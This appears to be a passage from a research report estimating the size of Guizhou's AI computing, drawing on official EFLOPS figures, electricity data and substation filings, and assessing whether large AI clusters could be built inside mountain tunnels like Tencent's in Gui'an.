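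Huawei has kept expanding. An environmental filing from March 2024, *贵安华为云数据中心高端园A4地块220kV变电站工程*, covers a substation for a plot in Huawei's "high-end park". *贵安华为云数据中心 AZ3 马场区域一期项目 220kV 变电站工程环境影响评价报告表* (Xu, 2025) covers another for the first phase of AZ3, a site at Machang. Cloud companies normally use "AZ" for availability zone, a group of buildings with its own power and network, so that a failure in one zone leaves the others running. Huawei apparently protects its services by spreading them over several sites.

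### The telecom operators' blocks

China Telecom's campus has grown to 15 main buildings and 135,000 servers, according to People's Daily Online's *Computing services revenue exceeds 80 bln yuan in SW China's Guizhou* (2026). Its AI capacity reached 10,000 PFLOPS in late 2025, Pan (2025) reported in *贵安三个数据中心入选“2025年度国家绿色数据中心”名单*. Staff told Pan to expect 5,000 more racks in 2026, on top of about 15,000. In August 2026 a campus manager told Guizhou Radio and Television that the site had more than 20,000 PFLOPS in total. By September the company had topped out two more AI buildings.

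China Mobile has turned its AI center into what it calls a token factory, which sells AI model output by the token, the word fragment that models read and write. China Unicom's center has more than 10,000 servers and over 80 customers, mostly government departments, internet companies, insurers and state-owned enterprises. All three operators use conventional multi-story or low-rise buildings.

### Banks, energy companies and other owners

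Many of the other centers in Gui'an serve a single company. The table lists the main ones, with the size or stage their owners or local newspapers have reported.

| Owner | Reported size or stage | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| State Power Investment | 1,450 racks, about 1,900 servers | Company systems, partly from Beijing |
| China Southern Power Grid | 500 of about 5,000 planned racks | Government and power-system data |
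| NetEase | 5,000 racks and 40,000 servers planned by about 2029 | Email, dictionary, music |
| Midea | About 1,600 racks | AI agents for homes and factories |
| China Construction Bank | The bank's largest data center | Banking |
| Bank of Communications | Launched in September 2024 | Banking |
| Industrial Bank | Launched in November 2024 | Banking |

The launch dates for the last two come from a chronology in Guiyang Daily (2025). The Bank of Communications center had recently entered service by August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI and Data Centers Surge in Guian as First-Half Electricity Demand Jumps* (2026).

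No published account describes any of these centers as built inside rock. The evidence is better for the energy companies, which have shown reporters around, than for the banks, which disclose little about their buildings. No bank is known to have dug a tunnel in Guizhou, though one would suit a bank's backup records well.

These centers also account for little of the province's AI computing. Most of their servers run email, payments or company software. One small exception is Southern Power Grid, with 300 high-density AI racks due by the end of 2026. A center owned by Gui'an Industrial Development Holding sprays its servers with insulating oil to fit up to 30 percent more computing into each rack. The same company led construction of Tencent's tunnels, but Guizhou Radio and Television did not describe the oil-cooled center as underground when it filmed the machines.

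### Domestic chips and the largest clusters

Guizhou relies heavily on Chinese chips. Guiyang Daily put the domestic share of Gui'an's AI computing at about 90 percent in June 2025. Data Centre Magazine's *Will Guizhou Emerge as China's AI Data Centre Powerhouse?* restated this as 90 percent of the hardware, which is a different measure because chips vary so much in performance. Neither publication names the chips in the remaining 10 percent, although most are presumably Nvidia's.

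Huawei's Ascend is the main domestic chip. The province's own AI center, for example, uses Huawei's Atlas 900 servers, according to Guiyang Daily (2024). Enflame, a Chinese chip designer, has also agreed to set up an AI center in Gui'an.

The province had more than 420,000 AI chips in August 2026, according to Guizhou Radio and Television. Dividing the official AI capacity by that number gives about 0.41 PFLOPS per chip, a little over 40 percent of an H100's performance. By the same measure, the Ascend chips at Huawei's Horinger site reach about 72 percent. Guizhou started buying AI chips earlier than Horinger, so it probably has a larger share of older ones.

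Tianyan News reports that Guizhou has China's largest single AI cluster built from domestic technology, but does not give its owner or size. Huawei's AI center is the most likely candidate. Its 110,000 chips would have supplied 33 to 44 EFLOPS in October 2024, at 0.3 to 0.4 PFLOPS each. Guiyang and Gui'an had reported a total of 35.56 EFLOPS two months earlier, so Huawei probably owned most of the province's AI computing at the time.

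A center with 110,000 chips does not necessarily run them as one cluster. Huawei's newest design, the CloudMatrix384, connects 384 chips so closely that they can work almost like a single machine, and a second, slower network joins these units. Mu writes that Gui'an has the largest CloudMatrix384. Every unit has 384 chips by design, so he presumably means the largest group of units. Huanqiu reported that Huawei also runs such groups in Wuhu and Inner Mongolia. Huawei launched the design in 2025, so most of the chips counted in October 2024 must have been in older machines with weaker links. The company has not published the size of its largest training run in Gui'an.

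In August 2026, the supercomputer maker Sugon exhibited what local media called China's first all-domestic cluster of 100,000 AI chips at the big data expo in Guiyang. Neither Guizhou Daily nor Tianyan News reported that Sugon had installed the cluster in Guizhou.

Training a large foundation model from scratch requires a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. A center with a few hundred PFLOPS is enough to train smaller models or run finished ones. Huawei's AI center has more than ten times that many chips, though not all of them are high-end. China Telecom's 20 EFLOPS would take nearly 50,000 chips at the province's average computing power per chip, so it may well exceed the threshold too, if enough of the chips share one network.

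### Training, film rendering and tokens

Xinhuanet wrote in October 2026 that several Chinese models, including Pangu from Huawei, Kimi from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek, were trained using computing in Guizhou. If this is right, the province has attracted work from at least two leading AI developers besides Huawei. But the article covers the subject in half a sentence, without quoting any of the three companies or giving the model versions, the number or type of chips, the data center or the dates.

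"Training" can also refer to very different amounts of work. Building a model from scratch can occupy thousands of chips for months, while adapting a finished model to a new task may take a few chips for a day. The claim that a model was trained in Guizhou is most convincing for Pangu, because Huawei owns the model, the chips and the data center. It is weakest for DeepSeek, because anyone can download its models. Huanqiu reported that several hundred customers run DeepSeek models on Huawei's cloud service, and a customer who adapts one of them in Gui'an is, in a sense, training DeepSeek in Guizhou, even if DeepSeek itself is not involved.

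Film rendering is much better documented. The Gui'an supercomputing center, which has 715 servers and other machines inside China Telecom's campus, rendered more than 40 percent of the effects shots in *Ne Zha 2*, the 2025 animated hit. Mu writes that the job took 80 to 90 days and would have taken an ordinary server hundreds of years. Still, the center is small, having delivered about 30 million chip-hours from its opening at the end of 2020 to June 2025. That is equivalent to some 770 chips running continuously, or about 0.2 percent of the number of AI chips the province now has.

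Sales of tokens are also modest so far. China Mobile's token factory processes more than 10 billion a day. Users across China consumed 140 trillion a day in March 2026, about 14,000 times as many. On the rough assumption that one chip handles 1,000 tokens per second, the factory would need only about 120 chips.

The figures for Ciyuanbao, a local company that resells AI models, are harder to reconcile. One Tianyan News article reports that its platform handles more than 10 billion tokens a day. Another gives a peak output of 300 million tokens an hour, which would total 7.2 billion a day even if sustained for 24 hours. The larger figure may include users' input as well as the models' output.

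More than 90 percent of the customers for Guizhou's computing are outside the province. Computing services brought in 82.4 billion yuan ($12.3 billion) in 2025, according to People's Daily Online. That is nearly 200,000 yuan for every AI chip the province had a year later, or more than half the per-chip cost of building an AI cluster in Qingyang. Renting out chips could hardly earn that much, so the total probably includes services that Huawei Cloud sells from its global headquarters in Gui'an but runs on machines elsewhere.

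### AI chips at Tencent's site

Several pieces of evidence suggest that Tencent has added AI chips in Gui'an, but none of them places the chips in the tunnel halls.

In August 2024, Guiyang Daily listed Tencent among the companies that had signed up to build AI centers in the area. A year later, Guiyang Daily (2025) reported that electricity use at Tencent's data center had risen by 517 percent in 2024. Data Centre Magazine instead gives 517 percent as the increase for all of Gui'an's data centers in early 2025, and reports that the area's total consumption rose by 54 percent. Both of the magazine's figures could be correct only if data centers had used barely a tenth of the area's electricity a year earlier, so Guiyang Daily's version is far more plausible.

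The sixfold rise in electricity use at Tencent's site in one year looks like the result of AI computing, because operators rarely add ordinary servers that fast. Electricity use in all of Gui'an New Area rose by about 0.93 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024. Even if Tencent had caused all of that rise, its site would have averaged only 21 MW in 2023. Huawei was also growing quickly, so the true figure must have been well below that. The tunnel halls were therefore probably not full in 2023, and some of the growth could have taken place there.

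The full tunnel halls would draw an estimated 28 MW at most, so a sixfold increase would fit inside them if the site started at 4.5 MW or less. In that case, Tencent could have just filled the halls with AI chips or ordinary servers. If the site started higher, some of the new machines must be in the buildings outside the hill. Tencent has published neither figure.

A June 2026 Guizhou Daily article promoting cave data centers comes closest to a direct claim, crediting the servers "inside the mountain" with supporting the continuous training of large AI models. The article's only operating example is Tencent's. The passage reads like a description of data centers in general, since it also credits these servers with real-time financial settlement, city management and smooth phone apps, and names no chip, model or customer.

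Mu, writing two months later, says the tunnels are for storing Tencent's most important data, as the company did when it built them. A manager at the site told Xinhuanet in November 2026 that Tencent felt confident about investing in computing there because the grid company's service had kept ahead of construction. He did not mention the tunnels. The campus therefore likely has AI chips, quite possibly including a few racks inside the hill, but nobody has documented a large AI cluster in the tunnel halls.

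### Costs, vouchers and delay

Guizhou's main selling point is price. A Huawei Cloud manager calculated that computing costs about 30 percent less in Guiyang than on the coast because of electricity, climate and scale. Guizhou Daily and Tianyan News both repeat the figure, Tianyan News in an appeal to investors, but neither shows the calculation.

The 30 percent saving is hard to believe for AI if it refers to total cost, because chips cost much the same everywhere. At the Qingyang cluster, doubling the electricity price would add only about 7 percent to the project's cost over five years. Cheaper land and buildings might widen the gap by a few percentage points. That figure is more plausible for running costs alone, or for storage and ordinary cloud services, where electricity and buildings make up more of the cost.

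The province also subsidizes customers. Since February 2024 it has issued computing vouchers that companies can use to pay part of the price of computing or data products from Guizhou. Under rules from November 2024, the vouchers cover up to 30 percent of eligible costs, with a limit of 1.5 million yuan for adapting software to domestic chips and 5 million yuan ($697,000) for training AI models, according to Data Centre Magazine. A third version of the scheme, introduced in April 2026, raised the general rate for AI computing from 3 percent to 30 percent and enlarged the fund to 140 million yuan.

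By August 2026, more than 270 companies and other organizations had received 138 million yuan in vouchers, or about half a million yuan each, and over 90 percent of them were from outside the province. The money helps small firms such as Suanjia, a Guizhou company with no server room of its own, which has put its subsidies into the software it uses to sell other centers' computing by the second. Suanjia has more than 50,000 users. But the vouchers are too small to explain the growth of the large campuses. The total paid out since 2024 is less than 0.2 percent of the industry's 2025 revenue, and at a subsidy rate of 30 percent, a fund of 140 million yuan can support only 467 million yuan of purchases.

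Network delay is low enough for most customers. Guiyang Daily gives the delay from Gui'an as 6 milliseconds to Chengdu and Chongqing, 10 to the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area, 16 to the Yangtze River Delta and 18 to the Beijing region, all within the 2021 plan's 20-millisecond limit for clusters. The capacity of links out of the province grew from 28,000 gigabits per second in 2021 to 60,600 in July 2025. Guizhou Daily reports that dedicated lines bring in model-training orders from technology companies on the south coast, although the 10-millisecond delay matters more for selling the use of trained models to customers in Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

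### How much of the capacity is in use

Provincial media put the utilization of Guizhou's computing at more than 96 percent. The number appears in the same promotional articles as the 30 percent saving, again without a definition or a method. Reports about individual data centers are less flattering:

| Place | Date | In use |
|---|---|---|
| China Telecom campus, racks | November 2026 | More than 80% |
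| Gui'an supercomputing center, servers | June 2025 | More than 80% |
| State Power Investment, racks | November 2025 | 35% |
| Guiyang and Gui'an, server capacity | August 2024 | 59% |

State Power Investment moved its entire Beijing data center to Gui'an in June 2024, but this filled only about 500 of the 1,450 racks there, with fewer than four servers in each. The company expects to reach 70 percent by the end of 2026, after bringing in the systems of its regional branches. It built ahead of demand, but it also controls that demand, so it may well meet this schedule.

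The 59 percent in the last row is the number of servers switched on, 811,000, divided by the 1.37 million for which there was room. In August 2025 Gui'an had powered 161,800 of its 1.45 million planned standard racks, or 11 percent. Most of the other racks did not exist yet, so the 11 percent does not show how much equipment was idle.

The official 96 percent figure and the half-empty rooms can both be real because the figure measures computing capacity, nearly all of which is in AI chips. Huawei probably owns a large part of those chips, while State Power Investment's 1,900 servers add very little to the total. If Huawei has leased out nearly all of its chips, the provincial average will be high even if many ordinary racks elsewhere are empty.

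Even so, 96 percent is probably the share of capacity that customers have reserved. Chips rarely run 96 percent of the time, because jobs end, machines fail and demand drops at night. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found in 2025 that the load on AI centers varied widely across the country, especially among those led by local governments or state-owned investors. Guizhou has several such centers but has not published separate usage figures for them.

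### Jobs, wages and debt

Critics mainly complain that the data centers have done little for people's incomes. Cartus Bo-Xiang You and Angela Glowacki of DSET, a Taiwanese research institute, told AFP that Guizhou's economy grew by an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second slowest of any province. They concluded that data centers bring heavy investment in land and equipment but have a limited effect on local incomes. On jobs, Andrew Stokols of Singapore Management University said that local governments hope data centers will attract other industries, but that the immediate benefits have been "elusive" in China and elsewhere.

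Zhang adds that Guizhou lost many workers to richer provinces for decades and lacks the skilled staff to build products that use its computing. In 2018, officials promoted Bainiaohe Digital Town, where vocational students labeled images for self-driving cars, as an opportunity for poor families. When Zhang visited in 2023, it was nearly empty, and resignation notices were stuck to the workstations.

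Data labeling has since recovered. Guiyang and Gui'an had 12,677 people in the business in July 2026, and the province wants 20,000. But labeling companies took in only 533 million yuan in the first seven months of the year, or about 6,000 yuan ($870) per worker per month. Average pay must be lower, because that revenue also has to cover rent, equipment and other costs.

The other complaint is debt. According to DSET, Guizhou ranked near the bottom of Chinese provinces in 2024 for both debt relative to revenue (30th) and debt relative to the size of its economy (27th). AFP attributes the burden to massive infrastructure spending and incentives for data center builders. The data centers' own share is probably small. Investment in computing facilities was a little over 22 billion yuan ($3.1 billion) in 2025, according to China Daily (2026), or about 1 percent of the province's economic output,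 and companies such as Huawei and the telecom operators paid for much of it. Zhang links the debt mainly to the building rush under Chen Min'er, who governed the province until 2017, and to the 2020 property crash. Guizhou also built thousands of miles of highways and high-speed railways through its mountains.

Officials reply that the province now sells a more valuable product. Huang Chaochun, Communist Party secretary of the provincial academy of social sciences, told China National Radio that Guizhou used to export energy and is becoming a supplier of computing, which turns its cool climate and clean power into income. This is fair, although most of the profit presumably goes to coastal companies.

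The residents AFP met in Gui'an were positive. A shopkeeper, Shu Peihua, remembered a barren mountain and now saw better transport and more business. Li Xixiu said that people in her neighborhood could find work nearby instead of leaving, and a pancake seller mentioned two new universities. AFP cautioned that China tightly controls dissent, especially over central government policy, and people who sell lunch to data center workers are among those most likely to benefit. Gui'an's population has grown from 174,600 to 458,000, according to Mu. But the area also has battery and electronics factories, which usually employ far more people than data centers do, and no published figures separate their effect from that of the data centers.

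## What the published figures say about Guizhou's actual size

Guizhou had 179 EFLOPS of computing capacity by October 2026, according to official figures, equal to about 181,000 H100 chips or one-sixth of Colossus 2. Nearly all of it is in Gui'an, where data centers' power use averaged 444 MW, including cooling, in the first half of the year. Tencent's tunnel halls, if full, would use about 5 percent of that power. These results depend on several conversions, some quite uncertain.

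### Official capacity since 2024

*Guizhou poised to become major player in global digital economy* (Yang, 2025) put the province's capacity at more than 57 EFLOPS in late 2024. China Daily reported more than 150 EFLOPS for 2025 and a target of 190 for 2026. The October figure comes from Xinhuanet. Two other figures cover Gui'an alone, and the one for July 2026 comes from *Gui'an New Area builds China's premier data and computing hub* (2026), an article on the province's English-language website.

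| Date | Area | EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Gui'an | 30.7 |
| Late 2024 | Province | More than 57 |
| End of 2025 | Province | More than 150 |
| July 2026 | Gui'an | 170.15 |
| October 2026 | Province | 179 |
| Target for 2026 | Province | 190 |

Growth has slowed sharply. The province added roughly 93 EFLOPS in 2025, or nearly 8 a month, but only about 29 in the first ten months of 2026. To reach 190 by the end of the year, it would have to add 11 in two months, almost twice its average pace in 2026. This is possible because a large cluster can add several EFLOPS on the day it opens. A shortage of chips could explain the slowdown, or officials may have counted some older machines for the first time in 2025.

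Guizhou has been vaguer about the following years. According to Xinhuanet, Su Xiang of the provincial communications administration promised at a press conference on October 30 that total capacity would rise steadily by 2030. Xinhuanet reported no EFLOPS target for the province.

Claims about Guizhou's share of national computing are harder to use. China Daily wrote in 2024 that Gui'an's 30.7 EFLOPS was 13.3 percent of China's total, but it compared Gui'an's capacity in mid-2024 with the national total at the end of 2023. Yang puts the province's share at 23 percent by late 2024, which implies a national total of only about 250 EFLOPS. Guizhou's share was about 8 or 9 percent when measured against the 1,880 EFLOPS of AI computing that China reported in March 2026. The apparent fall probably reflects changes in the national count more than any decline in Guizhou.

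### From EFLOPS to chips

In July 2024 Gui'an had 95,800 AI chips and 30.7 EFLOPS of computing capacity, according to China Daily. That is an average of 0.32 PFLOPS per chip. At that rate, 179 EFLOPS would take about 560,000 chips.

The average of 0.32 PFLOPS also helps identify the precision, which is missing from all the official figures. This average matches the FP16 rating usually given for the Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI chip at the time. Gui'an therefore probably counted FP16 calculations in 2024, though some data centers may have used a different method, and officials may have changed theirs since.

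The actual number of chips is lower than 560,000 because newer chips are faster. Guizhou Radio and Television reported more than 420,000 in August 2026, when the province had 176 EFLOPS. If nearly all the province's chips in July 2024 were in Gui'an, the province has since added about 325,000, averaging 0.44 PFLOPS each. A mix of seven chips like those from 2024 for every three like those at Huawei's Horinger site would give that average.

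The table shows how many chips of each type would have a combined peak of 179 EFLOPS. Blackwell is the generation of chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

| Type of chip | PFLOPS each, FP16 | Chips needed for 179 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Average in Gui'an, July 2024 | 0.32 | 560,000 |
| Average in Guizhou, August 2026 | 0.41 | 440,000 |
| Average at Huawei's Horinger site | 0.72 | 250,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 181,000 |
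| Nvidia Blackwell | About 2.5 | 72,000 |

About 1,000 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would match the province's official peak computing capacity. They would draw around 135 MW, and a single large building could hold them.

Even this comparison probably overstates Guizhou's computing power. Peak ratings don't measure memory or the links between chips, and Guizhou's chips are spread over many owners and buildings. Only 15 of the 27 large data centers Gui'an has attracted were operating in July 2026. If some of the newer clusters report 8-bit performance, their share of the 179 EFLOPS should be roughly halved.

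### From electricity to megawatts

Electricity use is a better guide to physical size, because a power company has to meter it. ChinaTechNews reported that "big data operations" in Gui'an used 1.93 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026. It attributed the figure to the Gui'an bureau of China Southern Power Grid, the regional grid company, and quoted Liu Yunbing, head of the bureau's marketing department.

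The first half of 2026 had 4,344 hours, so 1.93 billion kilowatt-hours works out to an average of 444 MW.

The 444 MW average includes cooling and other overhead. At a PUE of 1.2, the computing equipment averaged 370 MW. Gui'an's older average PUE of 1.3 would make it about 340 MW, and a PUE of 1.15 would make it 386 MW. These estimates are all around 40 percent of Colossus 2's 946 MW of IT power. The comparison slightly understates Gui'an's relative size because it measures Gui'an's actual use against Colossus 2's capacity.

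A six-month average also understates the latest level when use is rising quickly. Gui'an's data centers used 52.2 percent more electricity than in the first half of 2025, when they averaged about 292 MW. At that growth rate, their use would have reached roughly 490 MW by the end of June.

The bureau's figure could also include some offices, because ChinaTechNews does not define "big data operations". It could leave out customers of other suppliers, since Gui'an has plans for an "incremental" distribution network, a type that companies other than the main grid operator can invest in. Neither problem is likely to change the result by a factor of two.

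Gui'an's data centers used 62 percent of the 3.12 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity the area consumed in the half-year, and accounted for about 84 percent of the growth in its consumption. They used 1.8 percent of the electricity consumed in Guizhou as a whole, which was 104.78 billion kilowatt-hours according to Jiang Lijuan (2026), in *贵州新闻联播丨贵州省工业用电量上半年增长6.67%*.

Nationally, internet data services used 49.4 billion kilowatt-hours in the same six months, 44 percent more than a year earlier, as Wang Yueyang (2026) reported in *今年上半年全社会用电量同比增长5.3%*. This was about 1 percent of China's electricity use, or an average load of 11,400 MW. If the two categories are comparable, Gui'an had just under 4 percent of the country's data center load, less than half its share of the country's AI computing. This must be partly because other regions have more of the ordinary servers that use electricity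 but add almost nothing to an EFLOPS total.

### Do the chips and the electricity agree?

The two conversions can be checked against each other because they cover the same place. In July 2026, AI machines supplied at least 98 percent of Gui'an's 170.15 EFLOPS, or about 167 EFLOPS. That equals the computing power of 169,000 H100s. The table shows how much IT power the AI machines would need at full load if they were as efficient as the chips at three sites that Epoch AI has studied.

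| Site used for comparison | Watts per H100-equivalent | IT power for Gui'an's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 850 | 140 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | 2,100 | 350 MW |
| Huawei Wuhu | 3,720 | 630 MW |

The average chip in Guizhou is slower than those at Horinger and a little faster than those at Wuhu, so the power requirement should be between 350 and 630 MW. Scaling by performance per chip gives about 500 MW.

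Gui'an's servers of all kinds drew an average of only about 370 MW. Nobody publishes how much of that ordinary servers used, but if it was 100 to 200 MW, the AI chips averaged 170 to 270 MW, between a third and a little over half of their estimated full load.

If ordinary servers' power use stayed roughly constant, comparing growth avoids having to guess it. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, average demand rose by 152 MW, of which 127 MW was IT power. If the province's capacity grew evenly during 2025, Gui'an added about 80 EFLOPS over the same period. Each additional H100-equivalent therefore used about 1,600 watts, three-quarters of the full-load figure for Horinger. If most of the new chips arrived late in 2025, the result falls to about 1,250 watts.

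Both checks suggest that the official capacity figure is accurate to within about a factor of two. They also suggest that the chips do not always run at full load, which is further evidence that the 96 percent utilization reported by provincial media refers to reserved capacity. Some chips may also be installed but not yet in service.

A much larger gap would have been more revealing. If Gui'an had used only 100 MW, many of the reported chips must have been switched off, missing or counted twice, while 1,500 MW would probably have meant that the area had far more computing than it reported. The electricity figures show no sign of a large undisclosed AI cluster among the registered data centers.

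The published figures also limit what else could be on the same grid. Everything in Gui'an apart from data centers averaged 274 MW, which has to cover battery and electronics factories, universities, shops and more than 450,000 residents. That total could hide a secret site of a few tens of megawatts, but not one the size of Colossus 2. A military facility could have its own power plant or be missing from the published statistics, so this limit applies only to what the bureau counts.

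The money spent in 2025 fits the reported growth less well. At 0.32 to 0.44 PFLOPS each, 93 EFLOPS would take about 210,000 to 290,000 chips. Guizhou invested a little over 22 billion yuan in computing facilities that year, or 76,000 to 105,000 yuan per chip, including buildings and power equipment. The planned cluster in Qingyang costs 366,000 yuan per chip.

Huawei pays less for its own chips than a customer would, and older models are cheaper. The investment statistics may also leave out servers that a company bought through an office in another province. Still, the low figure is a reason to suspect that some of the capacity counted as added in 2025 already existed.

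### Two Huawei substations

Environmental filings for two Huawei substations give their electrical capacity, which is easily mistaken for use. Li Xiaobo, Jiang Diancheng and colleagues (2024) assessed the plot A4 substation in *贵安华为云数据中心高端园 A4 地块 220kV 变电站工程*, and Xu assessed the AZ3 substation. The same provincial institute prepared both documents, and the designs are nearly identical. Each substation starts with three 100 MVA transformers and has room for eight.

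Each site therefore starts with 300 MVA of installed capacity and has a planned capacity of 800 MVA. The five later transformers are optional. Xu writes that Huawei will add them according to actual demand, although the environmental assessments already cover all eight.

Usable capacity is lower than either figure. Some transformers have to be kept in reserve in case others fail, and cooling uses some of the power the rest deliver. The table assumes that each MVA delivers 0.95 MW and that both sites achieve a PUE of 1.15, the design value Xu gives for AZ3.

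| IT power each substation could support | Three transformers | Eight transformers |
|---|---|---|
| With no spare capacity | 248 MW | 661 MW |
| With one transformer in reserve | 165 MW | 578 MW |
| With half the capacity in reserve | 124 MW | 330 MW |

Large data centers often give each server two independent power supplies, either of which can carry the full load. For such sites, the last row is the safest guide. It implies that the two substations could support about 250 MW of computing equipment at first and 660 MW when complete. Simply adding up the planned transformers would give 1,600 MVA, more than three and a half times the average demand of all data centers in Gui'an combined.

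The power lines could impose a lower limit. Each substation has two 220-kilovolt lines at both stages, so if one failed, the other would have to carry the whole load. Neither assessment covers the lines, whose capacity depends on their conductors.

Actual demand can be far below even the usable capacity. To predict the electromagnetic fields around plot A4, Li Xiaobo and colleagues used measurements from a public substation in Qianxi, elsewhere in Guizhou. Its three 180 MVA transformers each carried about 133 amperes at 230 kilovolts. This is 53 MVA per transformer, just under 30 percent of capacity. Huawei's substations may be more heavily loaded, since data centers run day and night, but neither filing includes a load forecast.

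The same caution applies to smaller sites. The Bank of Communications' data center in Gui'an has 94 MVA of transformers and two dedicated lines, according to ChinaTechNews. If either line can supply the entire site, half the transformers are probably backup. The computing equipment could then draw at most 34 to 39 MW, and a newly opened bank data center is likely to use much less.

The planned size is still significant. The eight-transformer design has such a large total capacity that Li Xiaobo and colleagues could not find a suitable substation in Guizhou to compare it with, so they used one at a power plant in Jiangxi province. Huawei evidently wanted the option of adding several hundred megawatts in Gui'an, whether or not it can get enough chips to use them.

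The provincial grid company's review asked Huawei to put the A4 substation into service by September 2024 and said the approval would need another check if Huawei missed that date. AZ3 was under construction in March 2025, and its substation was expected to take nine months. The filings predate both deadlines, so they show what Huawei intended to build but not what is running now.

### What the filings disclose

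The filings give coordinates for the center of each substation to a thousandth of a second of arc, or about 3 centimeters on the ground. These coordinates place the two sites about 8 kilometers apart. Plot A4 covers 26 hectares, with around 200,000 square meters of planned floor space, half of it in the first phase. AZ3 covers 25 hectares, with about 240,000 square meters of planned floor space.

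Xu lists the main structures at AZ3: four server buildings, four platforms for backup generators, a building for telecom operators' equipment, a switching station and the substation. Each site houses its transformers in a single two-story building, 15 meters high, with no basement. The one at A4 measures 136 by 40 meters. Li Xiaobo and colleagues include the grid review, which lists Dangwu and Machang as the substations at the other end of the two power lines.

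Neither filing gives the number of servers, the type of chips or the generators' output. An outsider can therefore find every important building and estimate an upper limit on its power, but cannot tell how much AI computing is inside.

Chinese rules require an environmental assessment before construction begins on a power transmission project. A commercial tunnel data center that needed its own 220-kilovolt substation would therefore normally have a public filing similar to A4's. But the institute that prepared the A4 filing had to certify that it contained no state secrets, so the lack of a public filing would not rule out a classified project.

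### The tunnel halls beside these totals

Tencent's tunnel halls, with an estimated 15 to 25 MW of IT power, are small beside any of these totals.

| Compared with | IT power | Tunnel halls' share |
|---|---|---|
| One Huawei substation, three transformers, half in reserve | 124 MW | 12–20% |
| One Huawei substation, eight transformers, half in reserve | 330 MW | 5–8% |
| All Gui'an data centers, average for early 2026 | About 370 MW | 4–7% |
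| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 2–3% |

A single 100 MVA transformer could supply the tunnel halls more than three times over, but they are not unusually small for a data center. When full, the halls would use 17 to 28 MW, including cooling, while Gui'an's 444 MW divided among 15 operating centers is about 30 MW each. Huawei's and the telecom operators' campuses probably raise that average, so many of the other centers must be smaller than the tunnel halls.

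The halls' share of AI computing is probably lower than their share of power, because Tencent built them to store data. If Tencent replaced every server there with chips like those at Horinger, 15 to 25 MW would support 7,000 to 12,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 to 7 percent of Guizhou's official capacity. This is an upper estimate for the existing power supply.

The tunnels' share is also likely to shrink. If electricity use at Gui'an's data centers kept growing by 52 percent a year while the tunnel halls stayed the same size, the tunnels' share would halve in about 20 months.

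## Whether large AI clusters could be built inside Guizhou's mountains

Tencent's tunnels can support two conclusions. One is that China has already shown it can put a large data center inside a mountain, and could build an AI center the same way with different machines. The other is that a 15 to 25 MW storage vault is poor evidence about a site of several hundred megawatts, which would depend on much more equipment outside the rock. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success, because protecting chips from destruction inside a mountain is much easier than keeping them running there.

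### Evidence that China can already do it

Tencent's builders finished excavating in four months and began trial operation within a year of starting work. Vertiv says it finished its work inside the hill on time despite difficult conditions in the tunnels. It also chose different power supply designs for racks of different densities. AI racks would need much heavier equipment, but factories could still assemble most of it, and crews could join the modules on site.

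Chinese engineers have built far larger underground spaces in the region than Tencent's. The underground powerhouse of the Goupitan dam, on Guizhou's Wujiang river, is cut into karst limestone and holds five 600 MW turbines. At full output, its generators lose perhaps 30 to 60 MW as heat, more than the servers in Tencent's tunnels produce. River water carries this heat away.

Farther down the same river, in what is now Chongqing, soldiers started digging a plutonium plant called Project 816 into a mountain in 1967. It has about 104,000 square meters of floor space, more than three times as much as Tencent's tunnels, and its designers planned to cool the reactors with water from the Wujiang. The government canceled the project in 1984, before the plant ever operated.

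A tunnel would also protect the advanced AI chips, which are scarce and would be the hardest part of an AI center for China to replace. Chinese factories make electrical transformers and cooling equipment in large numbers, and an operator could keep spares inside the hill. A tunnel that kept 100,000 chips intact would be very valuable even if an attack stopped the center for three months.

### How many AI racks would fit

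The tunnels have more than enough floor space for a large AI cluster. Suppose a builder emptied the 30,000 square meters that the South China Morning Post reported, gave a quarter of the floor to racks, and used the rest for power equipment, pumps and corridors. At 4 square meters per rack, including aisle space, 1,875 racks would fit. At 130 kW each, they would draw 244 MW, about a quarter of the IT power of Colossus 2.

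All three assumptions are guesses, so the table varies them. The 35-kilowatt figure is roughly the average power per rack in Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which spreads 384 chips over 16 racks and draws about 560 kilowatts.

| Case | Floor for racks | m² per rack | kW per rack | Racks | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 25% | 4 | 130 | 1,875 | 244 MW |
| More room for equipment | 10% | 4 | 130 | 750 | 98 MW |
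| Wider spacing | 25% | 8 | 130 | 938 | 122 MW |
| Huawei racks | 25% | 4 | 35 | 1,875 | 66 MW |
| Cautious on all three | 15% | 6 | 35 | 750 | 26 MW |

Only the last case is close to the tunnels' estimated current load. Rack space is also limited, since the halls probably hold around 3,000 ordinary racks when full.

Power and cooling would limit a cluster's size long before floor space did. The 244 MW case would need at least ten times the present power supply. Air cooling would require intakes with nearly six times the combined area of the five entrances. Water could carry the heat out through about three large pipes in each direction, but the operator would need either about 150 chillers outside, at the ratio used at Colossus 2, or a large field of dry coolers.

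With chips like those at Huawei's Horinger site, 244 MW would support about 116,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses a training run of roughly that size to test whether a country could hide AI development. It estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 150 MW, including 70 MW for the chips themselves. The 244 MW cluster would have about a tenth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

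The tunnels' length would complicate networking slightly. The optical links usually used in the first layer of the network reach about 50 meters, according to Teague and colleagues. In tunnels about 200 meters long, many connections would need longer-range optics, which cost more but are widely available.

### What excavation costs and how long it takes

Digging tunnels is cheap compared with buying chips. Tencent's tunnel project cost 820 million yuan, or about 27,000 yuan per square meter of tunnel floor, and this probably included some power and cooling equipment. The planned cluster in Qingyang is priced at 366,000 yuan per chip with everything included. At that price, 244 MW of domestic chips would cost around 60 billion yuan, and a second set of tunnels like Tencent's would add about 1.4 percent.

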